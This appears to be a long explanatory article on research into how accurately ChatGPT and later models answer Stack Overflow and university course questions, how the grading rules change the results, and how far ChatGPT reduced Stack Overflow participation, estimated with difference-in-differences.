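Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, graded the human answers by the same rule as the model's. They collected 624 questions from 2022 about Python and Java, each with an accepted answer and more than five upvotes. Seven people with at least two years' programming experience rated both answers to each question in a sample of 40. Each question was meant to have two raters, but raters skipped 17% of the ratings because they didn't know enough about the topic.

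| | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully address the question | 84% | 52% |
| Partly address it | 2% | 21% |
| Don't address it | 14% | 27% |
| Contain a factual error | 2% | 27% |

So even accepted answers fell short about one time in six. The other two teams used the accepted answer as the standard, which hides such failures. ChatGPT's disadvantage in this test was 32 percentage points, not the 48 points by which it missed a perfect score. With so few ratings, its 52% has a margin of error of at least 12 points.

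The gap was smaller in a study of privacy questions by Delile and colleagues. According to *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023), they found that ChatGPT's answers were about as correct as the accepted ones for 56% of questions, and that the human answers were slightly more accurate for the rest.

### When developers prefer ChatGPT

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), led by a different Kabir, was the most favourable to ChatGPT of these studies. It used 130 Stack Overflow threads that Java programmers had cited in their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted or highest-scoring human ones. They found none of the human or ChatGPT answers "fundamentally wrong" and judged ChatGPT's better for 97 questions (75%).

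Their criteria were relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and how easily a programmer could reuse the code, but not correctness. For a question about reading and writing the Windows registry from Java, they preferred ChatGPT's two short pieces of code to a human answer with 386 lines of code and little explanation. But ChatGPT's first piece of code takes the constant `HKEY_CURRENT_USER` from `Advapi32Util`, whereas the library it uses defines that constant in `WinReg`. The code would not compile as printed, so the answer would count as incorrect under the Purdue team's rule.

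Thirty Java developers then compared ten pairs of answers each, without knowing the sources. They called ChatGPT's answers correct in 231 of 300 ratings (77%) and the human answers in 206 (69%). They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 ratings (68%), almost the reverse of the Purdue result.

The choice of answers explains much of the reversal. Most of the ChatGPT answers used at Purdue were known to be incorrect, while few of those the developers judged seem to have had serious errors. Two thirds of the developers also had only one or two years' experience with Java. Nobody checked their judgments of correctness against a separate standard, and the Purdue participants' mistakes suggest that such judgments can be too generous.

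The developers' preferences correlated strongly with readability (0.70) and informativeness (0.73), but only weakly with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26). Kabir, Hassan and colleagues point out that when both answers are correct, correctness is no reason to prefer either one. But on one question about faster code, the developers preferred ChatGPT's answer, while the researchers were sure the human solution was more efficient.

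ChatGPT did worse when its code had to fit into an existing program. The researchers gave it 48 Java files with a change to make in each, and it succeeded with 22. In one task, it had to write a function that checks whether a network port on a given computer is free. Its code was reasonable in general but ignored the name of the computer. To count as a success, the new code had to follow the same logic as the code the project's developers had written, so a workable alternative could fail.

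### Similar wording, wrong answer

To avoid grading answers by hand, Da Silva and colleagues used a program to compare each generated answer with the accepted one. They randomly chose 768 questions with accepted answers, half from the five months before ChatGPT's release and half from the five months after, and put them to GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b, a small Meta model that people can run on their own machines. The program converted each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for the generated and accepted answers. The average was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.62 for LLaMA.

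Neither number is an accuracy rate, as two of the paper's examples show. In the first, a Java programmer has a list of colours and their codes, but two codes are missing, and the programmer wants the names of the colours without codes. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints the Java code. LLaMA's answer looks through the codes instead of the names, so it returns two empty values. It is useless but nearly identical to the human answer, and it scored 0.89.

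In the other example, somebody wants to export a PDF from Power BI, a Microsoft program for business reports, with a text box that readers can fill in. The accepted answer is that this isn't possible. ChatGPT correctly gave the same answer but also suggested alternatives, and its similarity score was 0.10.

Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a good answer can get a low score. They also asked the two models to judge whether the answers in each pair had the same meaning, but this didn't work either. ChatGPT rated 22% of the pairs as having low similarity and LLaMA 7%, while a researcher who read a sample put the share at about 44%. ChatGPT's ratings were also not very consistent when it judged the same pairs three times.

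### One answer under two rules

The main results look like this side by side:

| Study | Model | Questions | Grading rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 200 on Python and JavaScript, from 2022 | The solution works or has support in the documentation | 73% correct |
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 517, balanced by views, age and type | No errors anywhere in the answer | 48% correct |
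| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 40 on Python and Java, from 2022, with more than five upvotes | The answer fully addresses the question | 52%, against 84% for human answers |
| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, researchers' comparison | GPT-3.5 | 130 older Java threads cited on GitHub | Better than the best human answer, mainly in presentation | 75% better |
| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, developer survey | GPT-3.5 | 32 of those threads | Developers think the answer is correct | 77% of ratings, against 69% for human answers |
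| Da Silva and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b | 768, from 2022 and 2023 | Similarity to the accepted answer | 0.64 and 0.62, not accuracy rates |

An answer that Kabir and colleagues print as an example of wordiness shows how much the rule matters. The person asking wants to know which of three JavaScript tests is best for checking whether a variable exists, whatever its value:

```
if (elem)
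if (typeof elem !== 'undefined')
if (elem != null)
```

The accepted answer recommends the second test. ChatGPT describes all three and explains that the second is more precise than the first. But it also wrongly says that the first test, `if (elem)`, is true when the variable holds zero, an empty string or null. The test is false for all of these values, and the claim contradicts ChatGPT's previous sentence, which correctly excludes zero.

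This answer could pass under the rule used by Hasan and colleagues, because it contains the accepted solution and the code works, but it fails under the Purdue rule because of the false statement. Raters using Xu and colleagues' categories might choose "partly", since the answer never singles out one of the three tests.

Each verdict is reasonable for a different reader. A programmer who copies the second test will never notice the mistake, but a student who remembers the explanation may later write `if (score)` to check whether a player has a score, and the program will ignore players with zero points.

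The Purdue figures allow a rough estimate of accuracy under a more lenient rule. Between 54% and 82% of the incorrect answers had a conceptual or code error, depending on how many had both. The other 18% to 46% had only factual or terminology errors. If all of those counted as correct, accuracy would rise from 48% to somewhere between 57% and 72%. The top of that range is too high, because some factual errors, such as recommending a function that can't do the job, also ruin the solution.

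The figures from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their raters found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers fully addressed the question and another 21% partly did, for a total of 73%, the same rate that Hasan and colleagues found. The exact match is luck, given the small samples, but the results are consistent with a model that got about half of its answers entirely right and offered something useful in about three quarters.

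### How the choice of questions changes the score

The rule can't explain all of the disagreement, since accuracy in the Purdue study varied by 13 points with a question's popularity, even though the study used a single rule. A third of its questions had hardly any readers, and such questions are often about unusual problems. By contrast, programmers had found the Java threads from GitHub useful enough to cite, and many of those threads are about common tasks such as joining two arrays.

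All of those threads were also online before GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues accept that the model may have seen them but doubt that this made much difference, because the training data was so large. The Purdue results give some reason to think it did make a difference, since ChatGPT was more accurate on older and more popular questions.

The high score in the test by Hasan and colleagues is likely due to the lenient rule, and perhaps also to the choice of two very common programming languages. Memorization doesn't explain it, because the questions were newer than the model's training data.

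### Longer or shorter than human answers?

Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were on average 25% longer than human ones, while Hasan and colleagues found that GPT-3's were up to 66% shorter. Part of the difference comes from the models. The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, often left out code, which all the human answers in Hasan and colleagues' test contained.

But Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, as the Purdue team did, and still found that human answers were about 1.8 times as long in words. Their token counts show where the difference lies:

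| Average length in tokens | ChatGPT | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 266 | 214 |
| Xu and colleagues, Python | 236 | 387 |
| Xu and colleagues, Java | 219 | 345 |

ChatGPT's answers were similar in length across the two studies, but the human answers differed much more. Xu and colleagues included only questions with more than five upvotes, which probably attracted longer and more careful answers than the little-read questions in the Purdue sample.

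Average lengths also don't show how a typical pair of answers compares. Suppose five human answers have 50, 60, 80, 100 and 1,000 words, and ChatGPT writes 150 words each time. The human average is 258 words, so ChatGPT's answers are 42% shorter on average, but four of the five are longer than the human answer to the same question.

In the data from Xu and colleagues, too, the average human answer was much longer, but ChatGPT's answer was the longer one for 324 of the 624 questions (52%). The text of their paper gives this share as 8%, which doesn't match the counts in their table. The human answers in the Purdue study were just as uneven in length, averaging 214 tokens with a standard deviation of 246, while the standard deviation for ChatGPT's answers was 88. A few people wrote very long answers and many wrote a few lines, while ChatGPT usually gave a medium-sized explanation whether or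 not the question needed one.

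## How accurately later models answer forum and course questions

In early 2023, GPT-3-class models answered between 48% and 73% of Stack Overflow questions correctly, depending on the grading rule and the choice of questions. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) reported that by late 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview gave acceptable answers to 95.5% of older Stack Overflow questions and 83% of newer ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models of November 2026 solved 96% to 98% of simple problems on a single try. The same models were less reliable when they had to solve each problem and its close variants every time.

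### Older and newer Stack Overflow questions

Shah and colleagues at Prosus, which owns Stack Overflow, built two tests from questions on the site and its sister sites. StackEval has 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023 and covers 25 programming languages. StackUnseen has only questions from after September 2023, which the researchers planned to replace twice a year so that models would always be tested on questions that were not in their training data.

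Each question needed at least one upvote and an accepted answer with at least one upvote. The researchers dropped questions and answers with images or links, as well as very long ones, and reviewed the rest by hand for clarity and accuracy. The remaining questions are probably clearer than those the site usually receives.

Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, grades the new answers. It receives the question, the accepted answer and the new answer, reasons step by step, and gives the new answer a score from 0 to 3. A score of 2 means the answer is accurate and lets the user carry on without more help. Scores of 2 and 3 count as acceptable. This rule is somewhat stricter than the one Hasan and colleagues used, but more lenient than the Purdue rule.

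| Model | StackEval (2018 to 2023) | StackUnseen (2024) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.7% | 71.6% | 19.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 47.9% | 28.6 |

The public leaderboard, ProLLM's *StackUnseen*, lists 194 questions from March to May 2024. The scores in the table are consistent with that number, since 83.0% is 161 of 194 and 55.7% is 108. With so few questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for o1-preview and seven for GPT-4o. The leaderboard page dates from November 2024. Models released in 2026 were probably trained on these questions, so their scores would not measure how well they answer unseen ones.

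The grader, GPT-4 Turbo, also makes mistakes. Shah and colleagues had human experts grade answers to 136 of the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them 84.4% of the time, or 78.3% without the accepted answer and the step-by-step instructions. If it erred equally often in both directions, even a flawless model would score only about 84%. Since o1-preview scored 95.5%, the grader must rarely reject good answers from strong models. Many of its mistakes may come from approving bad answers, which would make the scores in the table a little too high.

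### Questions that nobody had answered

Every StackEval question had a human solution. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, did the opposite and collected 500 questions without a single answer. They started from about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Fixed rules removed questions less than two years old and those with few views or upvotes, which left 33,916.
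2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and a second model, o4-mini, rated both the question and the attempt. A question stayed in if it was clear, solvable in principle and had an objective answer, and if o4-mini gave the attempt at most a 40% chance of being right and experts at most a 70% chance of solving it. This left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers chose the final 500. Of these, 395 come from science sites, including those for mathematics, and 52 from technology sites.

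The second step guarantees low scores because it removes the questions that GPT-4o seemed able to answer. Before that step, o4-mini estimated that GPT-4o's answers had, on average, a 51% chance of being right. Models tend to grade too generously, so the true figure was probably lower. Still, many questions may have gone unanswered for years only because nobody volunteered to answer them.

Nie and colleagues had no accepted answers to compare with, so they built an automatic check with three stages. A model tries to work out the original question from the answer alone, then looks for errors of fact and logic, then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

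The researchers tried several versions of the check on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with known answers. In the most selective version, which combined two models, 40% of the answers that passed were correct, and three quarters of the correct answers failed the check. Under simpler checks, models also overrated their own answers or those of other models from the same developer. Shah and colleagues found no significant bias of this kind when the grader could see the accepted answer.

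The best model in the paper, o3-pro, passed the automatic check on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). Across all models, 144 questions had at least one passing answer. Experts and original askers checked 91 of these and found that ten had been answered correctly, including one from Stack Overflow. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the automatic check had missed.

The leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* also includes GPT-5, which passes the check on 88 questions (17.6%). None of GPT-5's answers has been confirmed as a solution, but people haven't checked them all. The count of solved questions is still ten, and the nine models listed all date from 2025. The leaderboard almost certainly understates what models can do now, at least in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues, for example, cite a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from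 November 2026.

### University exams and homework

Unlike a forum question, a course question comes from a teacher who knows the answer. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), Borges, Foroutan and colleagues collected 5,579 course questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. About 62% were multiple choice, and the rest needed a written answer.

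The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each question in eight ways that a student could easily copy. Three prompting methods asked directly for an answer; one of these included a worked example, and another told the model to answer as an expert. Three others had the model reason before it answered. The last two had the model review its first answer and let it change that answer.

| How GPT-4 answered | Average score |
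|---|---|
| Direct question | 55.9% |
| Reasoning first, without examples | 65.1% |
| Most common result of the eight | 65.8% |
| Best result of the eight | 85.1% |

Taking a vote among eight answers was hardly better than asking once for the reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% by the same vote.

These are average marks and not quite accuracy rates, because GPT-4 graded the written answers and those it called "mostly correct" earned 0.66 of a point. Teaching staff from 11 courses also graded a sample of 3,732 answers. Their average differed from GPT-4's by less than three percentage points, although the gap reached 26 points in one course. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. GPT-4 gave the same grade to only 61% of the answers that staff called correct.

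The 85.1% needs more caution, because it counts a question as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded. Someone who guessed at random eight times on a question with four options would include the right one with a probability of

1 − (3/4)⁸ = 0.90

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 did worse than chance, because it wasn't guessing at random and its eight answers were often the same. But it is easy to score high on multiple-choice questions under this rule. Borges and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a student may recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. The Purdue participants, however, often missed ChatGPT's errors, which shows that people can't always tell whether an answer is correct.

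With the vote, GPT-4 scored at least 50% in 89% of courses on the multiple-choice questions and in 77% on the written ones. With a pass mark of 70%, it passed only 38% of courses on multiple choice. It did well on code and text and worst on mathematical derivations. On a sample of bachelor's questions, it scored 38 points lower on those that teachers called very hard than on those they called very easy.

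GPT-4 was the leading public model in November 2023, and the weakness in mathematics is the finding least likely to hold today. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, reports that models now exceed 90% on popular academic tests such as MMLU. A current model would therefore very likely beat 65.8% on the EPFL questions, though by how much is a guess.

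The EPFL scores don't carry over to course assistants that work from lecture notes, because GPT-4 answered without the notes. These assistants search the notes for passages related to the question and give them to the model along with it. This helps when a course uses its own notation or the question is about a deadline. It also adds a source of error, since a model given last year's timetable will give the wrong exam date even if it reads the timetable correctly. A useful test would grade the search and the answer separately, and would include questions that the notes don't cover, where the assistant should say so.

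### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed their test to check whether a model that solves an exercise once will solve it again, or solve it with different numbers. A score of 97% doesn't show this, because it is an average over many questions.

Researchers wrote short problems, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or following an unusual formatting rule. They kept a problem only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people solved it. They then added three variants of each problem, with different names or layouts but the same logic, for a total of 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the answers with the known solutions.

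The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six. It has 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth prompt, and five of them avoid the wrong one. The score for the family is therefore

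1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

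The five best models average 85.8% in the last column. They made at least one mistake in about one family in seven, which is different from getting 14% of their answers wrong.

The table also shows two kinds of unreliability. Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, often gets a problem right on one try and wrong on the next, so asking again helps. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly gets the same few prompts wrong every time. If its errors were random, it would answer correctly 16 times in a row with a probability of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the actual figure is 92.4%. Four tries raise its chance of at least one correct answer by only a tenth of a percentage point. When Astra is wrong, a student who repeats the question to check the answer will usually see the same mistake again.

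Testing a model on variants of an exercise reveals more than repeating the same prompt. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a family of four, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on all six tries. A correct solution to one exercise is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve a similar one.

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that earlier models had got wrong, so these rates shouldn't be read as error rates for everyday questions. People also missed some problems. Individuals working with pen and paper solved 90.8% of the original ones, fewer than the best models did, and the selection rule guaranteed that this figure would be at least 75%. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

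A model's reasoning setting also affects how consistently it answers correctly. At its low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still got 94.9% of questions right on a single try, but the share it got right on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Two students who use the same model at different settings may therefore find it noticeably more or less reliable.

### Fifty questions at a 2% error rate

Suppose a learner asks 50 questions during a course, and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, one answer will be wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is

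0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

so the learner has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and a 26% chance of getting two or more. In a class of 200 students who each ask 50 questions, about 127 will get at least one. At GPT-3's rate of 73%, each of them would have missed out on a correct answer 13 or 14 times.

Some learners will notice the error. If they miss 39% of wrong answers, as the Purdue participants did, the chance that at least one gets past them is

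1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.39)⁵⁰ = 0.32

or about one learner in three. The 39% is only a rough estimate for a much older model. The rate could well be higher now, since people who have seen 40 correct answers in a row have less reason to check the next one.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. In practice they cluster in certain kinds of question, so one student may get no wrong answers while another gets several on the same topic.

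### New software, missing context and images

All the models in the StackEval table scored 12 to 29 points lower on the questions from 2024 than on the older ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to new technologies and recent coding practices. Some of the older questions and their answers were probably also in the training data, which would raise the scores on those questions. The newer questions may have been harder too. Models that reason at length lost fewer points than most. Reasoning can't supply facts about software releases missing from a model's training data, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

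The evidence is also two years old, and the models answered in one attempt without running any code. An assistant that looks up the current manual can avoid many of these errors. However, *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tested models on factual questions about code and found that even leading models still struggled at the end of that year.

StackEval doesn't test whether a model would ask for missing details, as forum users do in comments, because it allows only one reply and each question had enough detail for a person to answer it. UQ's filters also removed unclear questions. Beginners often don't know which details matter, so they may get worse results than either test suggests.

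Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism in *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* that tests like StackEval ask isolated questions and leave out the rest of the software project. GPT-3.5's trouble with existing Java files is a poor guide to how current coding assistants perform, because they can open a project's other files.

Models can also overlook context that the user did supply. In 8% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. Teachers often write exercises by changing one condition in a standard problem.

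The recent evidence is strongest on images. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include images, but errors were also about twice as common on prompts with images as on those without. By the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

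More reasoning does little to help with vision tasks, since a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on vision.

The high scores on forum and course questions don't reflect this weakness, because Shah and colleagues excluded questions with images, and Borges and colleagues excluded those with diagrams, figures or graphs. *Humanity's First Exam* only partly fills this gap, since many of its pictures are generated scenes and just seven of its 136 families are about reading charts.

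## How far participation on Stack Overflow fell, and how much of it ChatGPT caused

Users asked 207,169 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Nearly half of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most careful study of the first six months after the release found that ChatGPT reduced posts by about 15% on average, and about 25% towards the end. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the much larger fall since then.

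### The monthly counts

Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the public tool that Hasan and colleagues used. In this table, the August column comes from PPC Land, and the last column shows the counts as of 24 October 2026 from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | Earlier count | Count in August 2026 | Count in October 2026 |
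|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 108,563 | | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | | | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | | | 969 |

The counts for 2022 and 2024 come from hopeseekr, as cited in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), and the count for December 2025 comes from Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. The newest count is 808 questions from October 1 to 24, 2026. At that rate, the whole month would reach about 1,040.

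The counts leave out deleted questions, so the counts for recent months will fall as more questions are deleted. The count for March 2014 fell by only 35 between August and October 2026, while the count for December 2024 has fallen by about 30% since hopeseekr's count. So the real decline is probably a little steeper than the table shows.

Deletion can't explain why some counts later rose. The count for June 2026 was 58% higher in October than in August, perhaps because moderators restored questions or because the August data were incomplete. In August, PPC Land reported a 34% rise from June to July, the first sizeable rise in almost a year, but in the October data July's count was 31% lower than June's.

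Counts from unfinished months can also mislead. In January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the volume at about 300 questions a month. That figure probably covered only the first few days of January. PPC Land counted 2,910 questions for the whole month.

None of this matters much when the fall is more than 99%, but it does matter for judging whether the site has stabilised at around 1,000 questions a month.

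### The decline before ChatGPT

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each year peaked in 2016, at 2.18 million. It fell to 1.76 million in 2019, rose to 1.86 million in the first year of the pandemic and then dropped to 1.34 million in 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, when the monthly count peaked.

By November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, the monthly number of questions was 47% below its peak. That drop of 98,049 was 48% of the total decline of 206,200 between March 2014 and September 2026. The number fell much faster after the release, by about 71% a year compared with about 7% a year before it.

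Many users blame the earlier decline on how the site treats newcomers. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained downvotes. Experienced users have similar complaints. Hopeseekr, a top 1% contributor, asked one question in 2024, saw it closed almost immediately and stopped using the site.

The other common explanation is saturation, meaning the site already had most of the answers people needed. *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* (2022), written before ChatGPT came out, called this "a very plausible reason" for the falling activity. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) describes the same problem for people who answer questions. Newcomers complained that others had already taken the easy questions, and established users complained that new questions were getting worse. A rising share of questions went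 unanswered or were deleted or moderated.

Both explanations fit a slow decline much better than they fit the sudden change after November 2022, because neither the rules nor the size of the archive changed abruptly that winter. Demand also mattered, since people asked 6% more questions in 2020 than in 2019, even though the rules were the same and the archive was larger.

If the number of questions had kept falling by 7% a year, users would have asked about 82,000 in September 2026. The decline from 2020 until ChatGPT's release was faster, at about 15% a year, and at that rate they would have asked about 58,000. The count is now below 1,000, so by this rough estimate the older causes could explain only between a quarter and just under half of the questions lost since the release.

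*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* also describes AI as speeding up an existing decline. Part of its evidence is that Stack Overflow laid off 28% of its staff "even before" the AI trend. But the layoffs were in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so they aren't evidence of an earlier decline.

Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site in the network, offers better evidence that some problems began before ChatGPT. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on the site, which is for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the share of accepted answers that came from the site's most experienced users had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, which chat assistants can't have caused. The slump in cryptocurrencies in 2022 may also have contributed to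 the fall in questions.

In an August 2023 post on its traffic, Stack Overflow predicted that AI would create more programmers, who would bring new questions to the site. The number of new questions in December 2024 was 84% lower than in November 2022.

### How difference-in-differences works

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, researchers must estimate what would have happened on the site without ChatGPT (the counterfactual). One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on an affected site with the change on similar sites that were less affected.

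Suppose weekly posts on Stack Overflow fall from 60,000 to 42,000, or 30%, while posts on a comparison site fall from 1,000 to 900, or 10%. The method assumes that without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would also have lost 10%, falling to 54,000. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore the drop from 54,000 to 42,000, or 22%.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, applied this to weekly posts from January 2019 to early June 2023. They chose four comparison sites:

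- **Mathematics**, a Stack Exchange site for university-level questions, because the free ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. It scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.
- **MathOverflow**, for research-level mathematics, for the same reason.
- **The Russian-language Stack Overflow**, because it covers the same subject but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia.
- **Segmentfault**, a Chinese site for programming questions, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either.

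A change that affected only programmers, such as a wave of layoffs in the software industry, might not show up on the mathematics sites, and one that affected only programmers in the West might not show up on the Russian and Chinese sites. If both pairs give similar results, neither problem is likely to be serious.

In words, the equation says that the number of posts on a site in a given week depends on the site's usual level, on whatever affected all the sites that week, on the site's own long-term trend and, for Stack Overflow after the release, on ChatGPT. In symbols:

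IHS(posts) = α(site) + λ(week) + θ(site) × t + β × treated + ε

IHS is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. It makes sites of very different sizes comparable, because a 10% fall looks the same on each. α is the site's usual level, λ is the shared effect of the week, and θ × t is a straight-line trend for the site. The variable "treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the release and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of interest is β, the change on Stack Overflow that the other terms don't explain.

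They estimated β at −0.170. Since the equation uses a logarithmic scale, the percentage comes from the exponential function:

1 − e^(−0.170) = 0.156

or a fall of 15.6%. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of β, is 0.0607. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

−0.170 ± 1.96 × 0.0607 = −0.289 to −0.051

which corresponds to a fall of between 5% and 25%.

Even this wide interval may be too narrow. The calculation allows posts in the same month to be related but treats different months as independent, although a site that is quiet in March will usually be quiet in April too. Only one site is affected, so a problem specific to Stack Overflow that winter would also look like an effect of ChatGPT.

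### Why 15.6% is smaller than the raw fall

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to about 40,000, within six months of ChatGPT's release. That is twice the decline that ChatGPT is estimated to have caused.

Most of the difference comes from timing. The 15.6% is an average over the whole period, including the first weeks, when few people had changed their habits. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated each week separately, they found that the steady decline began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. A fall of a third in raw posts and a fall of 25% relative to the comparison sites fit together if posts would have dropped by about 11% anyway:

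0.89 × 0.75 = 0.67

That 11% covers the older decline and any seasonal lull. It is only approximate, because both of the other figures are rounded.

Before ChatGPT, the weekly number had been falling by roughly 7,000 each year. By Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' own figures, the loss of 20,000 in six months equals just under three years of that earlier decline, though they describe it as more than five. They may have meant that the number fell more than five times as fast as before, which is correct.

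Raw counts in other studies have the same limitation. For example, the 22% drop in answers that Da Silva and colleagues report after ChatGPT's release also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

### Votes and programming languages

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change after ChatGPT's release in the upvotes and downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks. If ChatGPT had mainly taken over bad questions, the remaining posts should have received better votes, so the site seems to have lost well-received posts along with poor ones. The remaining questions could still have been harder, because votes don't measure difficulty.

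The researchers also compared 69 programming languages. The comparison sites use different tags, so here they used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after ChatGPT's release with what would have happened if each language's earlier trend had continued. Most languages declined faster than before, and Python and JavaScript were among the most affected. The main exception was CUDA, which programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's graphics cards. Questions about it rose slightly, though not significantly, probably because more people were working on AI.

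Languages with more projects on GitHub lost more posts, with a correlation of −0.45. This would be expected if people switched to ChatGPT where it had the most training data and gave the best answers. Saturation could also play a part, since popular languages have the largest archives on Stack Overflow, but it builds up over years, and the test was for a change in the trend when ChatGPT was released. Salaries had no clear relationship with the size of the fall.

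A May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers also found lower participation among ChatGPT users, but the difference was much smaller. They were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than otherwise similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. Stack Overflow recruited most participants through its own site, so people who had already left were unlikely to take part.

### From 16% to 25%: the 2024 version

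The preprint's abstract gives a fall of 16%. In the journal version, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, put 25% in the abstract instead. It looks as if the estimate had grown by half, but it hardly changed:

| | Preprint, 2023 | PNAS Nexus, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | January 2019 to early June 2023 | January 2022 to May 2023 |
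| Scale | Inverse hyperbolic sine | Logarithm |
| Separate trend for each site | In the main equation | In an additional check |
| Coefficient (standard error) | −0.170 (0.0607) | −0.163 (0.0584) |
| Average fall in posts | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 5% to 25% | 5% to 24% |
| Average fall in questions | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Fall by the end of April 2023 | About 25% | About 25% |

The researchers only moved the later figure to the front. The 15% figure is the average effect over the first six months, while 25% is how large the effect had become by spring 2023.

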